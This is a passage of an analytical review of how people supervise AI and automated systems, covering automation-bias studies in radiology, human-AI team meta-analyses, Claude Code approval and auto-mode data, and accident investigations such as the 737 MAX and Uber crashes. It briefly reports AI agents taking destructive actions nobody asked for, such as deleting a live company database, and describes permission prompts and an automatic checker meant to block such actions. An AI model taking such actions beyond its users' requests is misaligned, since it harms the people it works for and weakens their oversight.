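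The researchers also replaced the human users with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results on each scenario did not predict how well real people named conditions. A designer who tests a product only on simulated novices could miss problems that real novices have.

### Who follows a wrong suggestion

Domain expertise should help people notice when a machine is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten images, which probably encouraged trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

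| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience performed almost identically when the system's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, experience made a large difference, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A company that tested such a system mainly on easy cases, where its suggestions are usually right, could wrongly conclude that a novice would supervise it as well as an expert.

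In the booking example, an approval prompt was the best choice only if the user caught more than 25% of the wrong purchases. Among the groups rating mammograms, the two less experienced ones fell just below that figure and the most experienced one was well above it. Rating a mammogram is very different from approving a flight, but the results show how the same prompt could be worthwhile for some users but not for others.

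Because every image came with a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 pilot study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, that also tested readers without help. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

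The tool's false alarms did much less harm. When it had wrongly marked a healthy image, readers correctly judged the image healthy 39% of the time, up from 21% without help. They may have quickly dismissed marks that looked wrong but taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the image was healthy. Eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less often at the cancers the tool had missed, but this drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the lower detection rate by itself.

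The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten readers and they always used the AI in the later round. AuntMinnie also doesn't break down the results by experience. Still, designers of other products should consider what people will infer when no warning appears. If a booking agent flags short connections but never checks passport rules, its payment page should list passport rules as unchecked.

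### Who gains from help overall

An expert who resists wrong suggestions may still benefit less from AI help than a novice, who can gain more from correct ones. In a study reported in 2024, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. Some became more accurate with the predictions and others less. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest radiology, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit.

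The radiologists' skill without AI was also a poor predictor of how much AI helped them. A simpler analysis would have suggested otherwise, because if researchers use the same X-rays to measure both skill and improvement, someone who has bad luck on the unaided readings will look both unskilled and greatly helped. When the analysts deliberately used the same X-rays for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more. The pattern disappeared when they measured skill on one set of X-rays and improvement on another. Claims that AI helps the weakest people most are worth checking for this error.

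The radiologists who did better without AI help generally still did better with it. How much each radiologist gained depended partly on how accurate the AI was.

More recent results with a stronger model also show similar gains across levels of seniority. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) tested 42 orthopaedic doctors on 40 cases before and after they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones, and the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. However, no group reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the cases.

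A capable model doesn't always help its users much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Medical training had not taught these doctors how to use the model to its full potential.

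Outside medicine, less experienced workers often do gain more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites gains of roughly 30% or more for novice customer-support agents, and larger gains for junior programmers than for senior ones. The difference from medicine may be partly because the model produces some of the work in these jobs, such as a reply or some code, while a radiologist has to decide whether a suggestion is correct.

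The same paper cites an experiment with management consultants. On tasks the AI could do well, consultants using it completed 12.2% more work and were 25.1% faster. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. Average gains are therefore a poor measure of how safely someone can supervise a system when it makes mistakes.

### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

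*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If accuracy had been the only concern, it would usually have been better to let the better of the two work alone.

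When people were better than the AI, the two working together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

One group of researchers whose work was included in the analysis used the same experimental design for three tasks. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In another, identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

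Users' expertise relative to the machine therefore matters more than their expertise in general. A traveller may know more about hotels than most people and still be worse than the software at spotting fake reviews. As AI improves, people outperform it on fewer tasks, so an interface that asks them to make the final decision could reduce accuracy in more cases, unless they can contribute something the software lacks.

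*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that the experiments pooled in 2024 mostly used older systems that sorted cases into categories. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, or 0.20 worse after the analysts excluded outlying experiments.

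Generative AI has therefore not removed the loss in the published experiments. But only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and peer-reviewed experiments often use models that are a year or two old. The analysts also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) provides a counterexample. People working alone answered 55.5% of its questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also did better than they had unaided on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The researchers attribute this to skill in working with AI, which includes asking it for useful information, checking for errors and knowing when to rely on it. This skill is closer to system experience and supervisory skill than to knowledge of a subject.

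Most of these experiments also give the person and the machine the same problem and compare their answers. But in the Lisbon example, the parent knows the school dates and whether the children can cope with a night flight, and the agent may not. The agent can't infer those facts from fares alone, so the parent can still improve the result even if the agent is much better at finding flights.

An interface can use this by giving each partner a different part of the task. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better relative to their stronger partner in experiments that divided the work than in those that didn't (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. A form that asks the parent for dates and constraints before the search would make better use of the parent's knowledge than a request to approve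 the agent's finished itinerary.

### Explanations for lay and expert users

The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor the type of participant made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, though it combined many different forms of explanation. Designers, by contrast, often expect experts to benefit from explanations that would overwhelm novices.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three forms of GPT-4 output. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI help. The second group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

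| What the radiologists saw | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed a correct AI diagnosis | Followed a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. For the list of five, following the AI means choosing its top suggestion.

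Only the group that saw step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without help. The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors are used to considering several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, which may discourage people from thinking of a sixth. A booking agent that ranks five flights could have the same effect. An unranked comparison might avoid it, but the experiment didn't include one.

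The researchers conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps doctors catch its errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. The reasoning seems mainly to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so part of the benefit of the step-by-step format may have come from more accurate advice. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases that all three formats got right or all three got wrong.

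The high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment had responded to written reasoning in a similar way. The radiologists accepted fewer wrong answers overall, but the tasks were too different to compare directly. Neither experiment provides good evidence that reasoning helped people reject more wrong answers than they would have if shown only the answer.

Specialists also differ in whether explanations help them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) gave 76 dermatologists AI predictions with and without explanations. Explanations raised their average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, but while 34 did better with explanations, 22 did the same and 20 did worse.

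People may need practice before they can use an explanation well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants this feedback.

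When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval for that estimate ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

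The idea is plausible, because a user can only learn which explanations to trust by finding out which answers were wrong. Many products don't help users find this out. A booking agent could, for example, report after the trip that its estimate of the airport transfer was 40 minutes too low. This would give the parent some system experience without a training course.

### Should novices get less detail?

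Most of the comparisons above used one interface for everyone, so they can show whether expertise affected performance but not whether novices and experts needed different interfaces.

| Evidence | Expertise compared | Did the best interface depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments reviewed by Kalyuga | Domain: prior knowledge of the subject | Yes, novices needed more guidance |
| Bean and colleagues | None: members of the public only | Not tested |
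| Dratsch and colleagues | Domain: experience in radiology | Not tested |
| Chest X-ray experiment | Domain and system: years, speciality, diagnostic skill and use of AI tools | Not tested |
| *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* | Domain: seniority | Not tested |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Domain and general IT skills | No clear sign of it |
| Berger and colleagues | System: feedback during the experiment | Possibly, explanations went with better results when people had feedback |

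The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did best with step-by-step reasoning whether they had more or less than 12 years' experience, and whether they were generalists or specialists. But splitting them by experience left only about a dozen people in each group, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. All of them were qualified doctors, so the experiment can't show which format would suit a patient.

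Novices and experts may need different amounts of guidance and evidence from an interface. Novices need guidance about what information to give and what to check. Experts can do without much of this guidance, as the expertise reversal effect suggests, but they still need the evidence behind a recommendation. Novices need evidence too, in a form they can compare with something they already know. The advice to keep things simple for novices and give experts the detail is therefore weak, because it doesn't distinguish guidance from evidence.

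For the Lisbon trip, the parent might see the flight dates beside the school holidays, with a question about whether they match. A travel agent could skip the question and see the fare rules and connection times. The parent's screen might well contain more text than the agent's.

Assigning these screens automatically would be risky, because job titles and years of experience are poor guides to who benefits from AI help. Letting people choose their own screen is more promising, but it may mainly save experts time. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, people who chose how much explanation they got from the automation did no better than people with a fixed setting.

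Supervisory skill is also almost untested, because none of these studies compared people trained to oversee automation with people who were not. The simulator studies of students and licensed operators come closer, but the operators also knew their plants far better. Records of coding agents mostly distinguish new users of a product from long-standing ones.

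## What records of real use show

Most records of people using adjustable autonomy in everyday work come from programming. Nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public API are in software engineering, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Anthropic also has records from its own programming agent, Claude Code, whose users work for months on projects they care about.

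### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

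Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, and it asks designers for better ways to watch and redirect agents. Its interpretation is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations.

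Self-selection is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in automatic approval. If someone signed up after 19 September and had completed 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its study in February, they had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily probably differed from the typical newcomer from the start, and people who disliked giving it freedom may have left. Everyone also began with manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred on the first day.

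Interruptions could rise without users watching more closely. A user who gets no approval prompts can stop an action only by interrupting. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions also don't correct a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

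Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff were also gaining experience, but they probably intervened less because the agent had improved.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code's users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the study measured change by date, not by each user's experience. However, the agent stopped to ask a question less often than people interrupted it, while Anthropic had found the opposite. Programmers who publish their logs are probably unusual, which may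 explain some of the difference.

Most corrections in these logs came after the agent had finished a turn. Users corrected the work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. A good stop button therefore supports only a small part of the supervision. Users also need an interface that lets them inspect finished work and reverse it.

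Frequent correction doesn't guarantee safe results, however. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they shared the writing with it, but a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in the agent-written code, compared with 0.15 in the shared code.

### Does experience make people better supervisors?

Surveys offer some support for both self-selection and a change in supervision. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. How much autonomy developers give agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the kind of work, though experience may be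 one reason developers differ.

Most of the developers (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve the remaining prompts with less scrutiny. This was true in 48 of 77 comparisons between kinds of work and kinds of action, and these developers were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve some actions without close review (70%, against 43% of other developers). This difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because heavy users hear about more problems.

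Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents while the agents were working, 33.6% had become less careful with prompts over time, and 20.6% approved by default.

Experienced programmers therefore seem to read prompts less and may watch the work more. We don't know whether watching more makes up for reading less, because these records don't show which mistakes everyone missed. The surveys also rely on people's own accounts of their habits.

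Programmers have advantages that other users lack. They need the agent's output, so they have a reason to look at it, and they can test whether it works. A parent who has an agent book a hotel can't test the booking before the family arrives. Anthropic warns that the shift to monitoring may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Drivers may become less attentive with practice. Unlike programmers, they usually get no visible result from watching carefully. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 29 people drove for four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. The pattern differed among the three groups,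 which had only nine or ten drivers each.

In their survey, Wu and colleagues first asked about autonomy using five roles, from operator to observer, taken from Feng and colleagues. People testing the questionnaire found these options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. If programmers struggle with the roles, the roles would probably make poor labels in products where users choose the level themselves, such as a family's booking agent.

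### Approving actions and rejecting plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but approve almost every prompt for a single action. The approval rate for these prompts was 97% by August 2026, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people click without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless and useful. A prompt's value depends on the share of bad requests that users catch, which can't be calculated from approval records because they don't identify the bad requests. The swapped-prompt experiment provides stronger evidence of inattention, since testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

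People may reject plans more often for reasons other than closer attention. A plan contains many choices that the user might dislike, and rejecting it loses little work because the agent hasn't started. Plans also cover the problems users most often want to correct. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

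This makes the plan a good place to ask about the user's intentions, although people in an earlier experiment sometimes made correct plans worse by editing them. A later prompt can cover consequences that weren't clear from the plan. Salerno and colleagues also suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A parent who refuses a flight may want the agent to look for another one or may have decided against flying altogether, and the agent can't tell which from a "No" button.

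Many users avoid permission prompts by granting standing permissions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run at least some commands without asking. Some allowed every command, and many more allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice gives the agent nearly as much freedom. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

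These choices aren't necessarily careless, since a programmer may run the agent in an isolated copy of a project, where a mistake does little harm. But a rule that allows Python is much broader than it looks, because it doesn't limit what Python may do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links problems with users' files to both automatic approval and uninformative prompts. "YOLO mode" is programmers' name for letting an agent do everything without asking. Of 290 reports about agents and files, the user's review was a factor in 105. Users had automatic approval on in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine even though the script can do anything.

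The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. That explanation is reasonable, but the counts alone can't establish it. They also don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because they leave out all sessions where nothing went wrong.

### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An automatic checker in this mode blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

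Auto mode also ignores standing permissions that would let the agent run almost any command, because they would bypass the checker. Narrower rules still apply. Users who had set their own default kept it, though some who had chosen another setting got a one-time invitation to switch. Large organisations and people using the agent through cloud services initially had to opt in.

Under the new default, a checker that doesn't tire does the review that users often skipped. Users now judge the finished work and handle the cases the checker can't settle, instead of approving each action. They might give each prompt more attention when there are fewer, but Anthropic's published figures don't show whether they do.

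To support the change, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with sessions that used auto mode. It looked only at sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a working company database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

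This comparison is much weaker than a randomised experiment, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who follow that advice will do their riskiest work with manual approval, which could produce a difference like this even if the two modes were equally safe. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, which could also bias the result, since the safety system may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

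The best setting may also depend on the user. Anthropic concedes in its engineering article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. A single default can't serve both that person and someone who approves everything, so the manual setting has to remain easy to find.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps the following week, extending it well beyond programming. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* sorted 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with its office-work agent and found that business processes and operations was the largest category. The evidence published for the August change concerned Claude Code, and it isn't clear that a checker good at spotting dangerous commands is equally good at spotting a message to the wrong client.

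The reversal also limits what the February figures can predict. Those users began by approving actions one at a time, which may have taught them what the agent tends to get wrong. Newcomers who start in auto mode won't get that practice unless the product provides it another way.

### Expertise in 400,000 programming sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tried to measure users' expertise in the task at hand, which is different from their experience with Claude Code. A model read the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and rated the user in each from novice to expert on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user corrected the agent more often than the agent corrected the user.

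The rating reflects a person's expertise in the task rather than their career experience. For example, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert by specifying exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and noticing when it mishandles a case.

A session counted as a "verified success" if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. "Trouble" meant evidence that something had gone wrong, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

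| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | About 5 | About 12 for experts |
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% from intermediate up |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% from intermediate up |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

A session counted as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, with little further gain for experts. If expertise caused the improvement, people may need only a working knowledge of the subject to direct an agent well.

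Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better, though they may be more likely to tell the agent they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success. As with the radiologists, a job title would be a poor basis for choosing someone's interface. But lawyers and accountants who choose a programming agent are probably unusual in their professions.

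These results are correlations. Anthropic compared sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group, but experts may still have chosen tasks that suited the agent better. A more serious problem is that the models rated expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes badly and the agent keeps correcting the user, the failure itself may make the user look less expert. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert and also creates the evidence needed for a verified success.

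Anthropic also can't see what happened after the session, so it doesn't know whether anyone used the code. The study didn't compare interfaces, so its figures aren't evidence that experts need a different one.

The abandonment figures show that novices may need help after several failed attempts. At that point, an agent could explain the problem in ordinary language and ask for something the user is likely to know. For example, an accountant might not understand an error message but could say what the total should have been. An experiment would be needed to test whether this would keep more people from giving up.

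### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Programmers usually supervise agents on their own projects. Other people increasingly have to check an AI system's work as part of a job, and they can end up checking too much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 experienced graders had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two exercises, each with 41 student answers. That allowed less than 15 seconds per answer, but most participants began by grading every answer again and comparing the marks, which they found slow and frustrating.

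The display contributed to this because it looked like an ordinary exam. One participant said, "I reverted to old habits". When the groups designed their own interfaces, they all included ways to sort or group answers so that people could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test because it would encourage people to grade everything again. This design is almost the opposite of an approval prompt, and it makes sense when mistakes can be corrected later and nobody has time to check every case.

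The researchers turned the results into 12 design considerations, including giving people varied work, making their role clear and showing them the effect of their interventions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes how they then tried some of these ideas in a real job. For three months, they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, in addition to teaching and grading.

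The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine, the researchers changed the interface:

- **Filter:** tutors could choose conversations by features such as length.
- **Sharing page:** tutors could post interesting conversations for one another.
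- **Feedback inbox:** tutors received responses to their comments.
- **Saving:** tutors could put a conversation aside for later.
- **Messages:** tutors could write directly to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding.

The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, mainly to shorten its explanations and make its hints less revealing.

Tutors valued the filter mainly because it let them choose conversations that interested them. The sharing page gave them a sense of community, and some had already been swapping anonymised conversations through private channels. Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards, and the other's rating didn't change. But seven rated the work's connection to other people the same as before or lower, perhaps because the sharing page had made them notice the lack of it.

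The tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks, and all the changes arrived together near the end of term, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one feature. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found. The tutors' discussions in two workshops are more useful for explaining why some problems remained.

The tutors still couldn't see whether their comments mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them change the assistant, so the comments affected it only once. An interface couldn't have shown results for comments that hadn't led to any.

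The tutors were also unsure how the assistant was supposed to behave. They noticed that they were giving contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard, show where reviewers disagree and help them discuss their differences, but the people responsible for the assistant have to set the standard.

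## What accident investigations show about interfaces

Usage records show how often people approve or interrupt a system's actions, but rarely what was on the screen when something went badly wrong. Accident investigators try to reconstruct that, along with what the designers expected the user to do. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done this for accidents involving airline pilots, a paid test driver and ordinary car owners. No official body investigated the 2025 case in which an AI agent deleted an investor's database, and much less is known about it.

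### Airline pilots and a hidden mode

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both aircraft had a new software function called MCAS. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by moving the stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. A high reading from a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air was enough to activate it. On both flights, the sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading.

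Indonesia and Ethiopia led the accident investigations, while the NTSB examined how Boeing had assessed the design. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the pilots could see the stabiliser's trim wheel turning and feel the control column getting heavier. But the faulty sensor also triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. Several checklists could have applied. The one that dealt with MCAS was for a runaway stabiliser, and required the pilots to flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor.

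Mode confusion occurs when someone doesn't know which mode an automated system is in, or what that mode does, and so misreads its behaviour. Typically, a pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another. The 737 MAX was a more extreme case, because the autopilot was off and the pilots had good reason to think they were flying the aircraft themselves. Before the first crash, the pilots' manual didn't describe MCAS.

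The Lion Air crew in Indonesia stopped MCAS for almost two minutes by extending the flaps, apparently without realising it. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The flap lever had no label to show that it affected MCAS.

The pilots' trim switches were just as misleading. Pressing them stopped MCAS and let the pilots bring the nose back up, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds later. Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but for these crews the movement kept stopping when they corrected it.

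Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the fault and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorised in training.

US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them on all its models. On this basis, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabiliser movement. The tests left out the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments that made the real fault hard to diagnose.

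By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had ordered a flight manual revision that described the symptoms and stressed the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS then activated again. Better information had helped the crew identify the fault, but turning the automation off did not undo its last action.

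The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The FAA should require manufacturers that assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly to account for every alert the pilots might receive at the same time, first on the MAX and then on other airliners. It should notify foreign regulators, develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and add those methods to its rules. It should also set standards for displays that help pilots find the main fault among many alerts, and then require them. These last two recommendations bear most directly on interfaces, because a cockpit can display every symptom correctly without showing the crew what to do first.

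### A test driver with little to do

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and a paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other". It wasn't programmed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each new label reset its tracking, so it failed to predict her path and identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

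Even then, the car couldn't brake hard by itself. Uber had disabled its system's emergency manoeuvres because they were erratic, and according to Streetsblog it had also turned off Volvo's automatic braking, which was incompatible with Uber's system. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, reports that the car alerted the operator about a second after recognising the emergency. That left roughly 0.2 seconds before impact, in which a car at 40 mph travels about three and a half metres.

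Uber's design relied on the operator to watch the road and notice danger without any warning. She had been driving for about 19 minutes before the crash. In an early interview, she told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display, but investigators later found that she had been watching a video on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identified the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the system.

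Uber had also made her job harder. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later admitted that it had underestimated how hard the operators' work was. A second person could have shared the monitoring and might have noticed a colleague looking at a phone.

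A better alarm could have helped only if it had sounded much earlier. For more than four seconds, the system had been unable to consistently classify what was in front of it, and it could have warned the operator that its classification was uncertain. But on ordinary streets, such a warning might sound so often that operators would ignore it.

The investigators' recommendations dealt mainly with management and oversight. One would require companies testing automated cars to submit safety assessments, as the US road-safety regulator noted in its reply (NHTSA, 2020). This focus fits the evidence from Tempe, where the display was a small part of the problem.

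### Car owners and a camera that watches the driver

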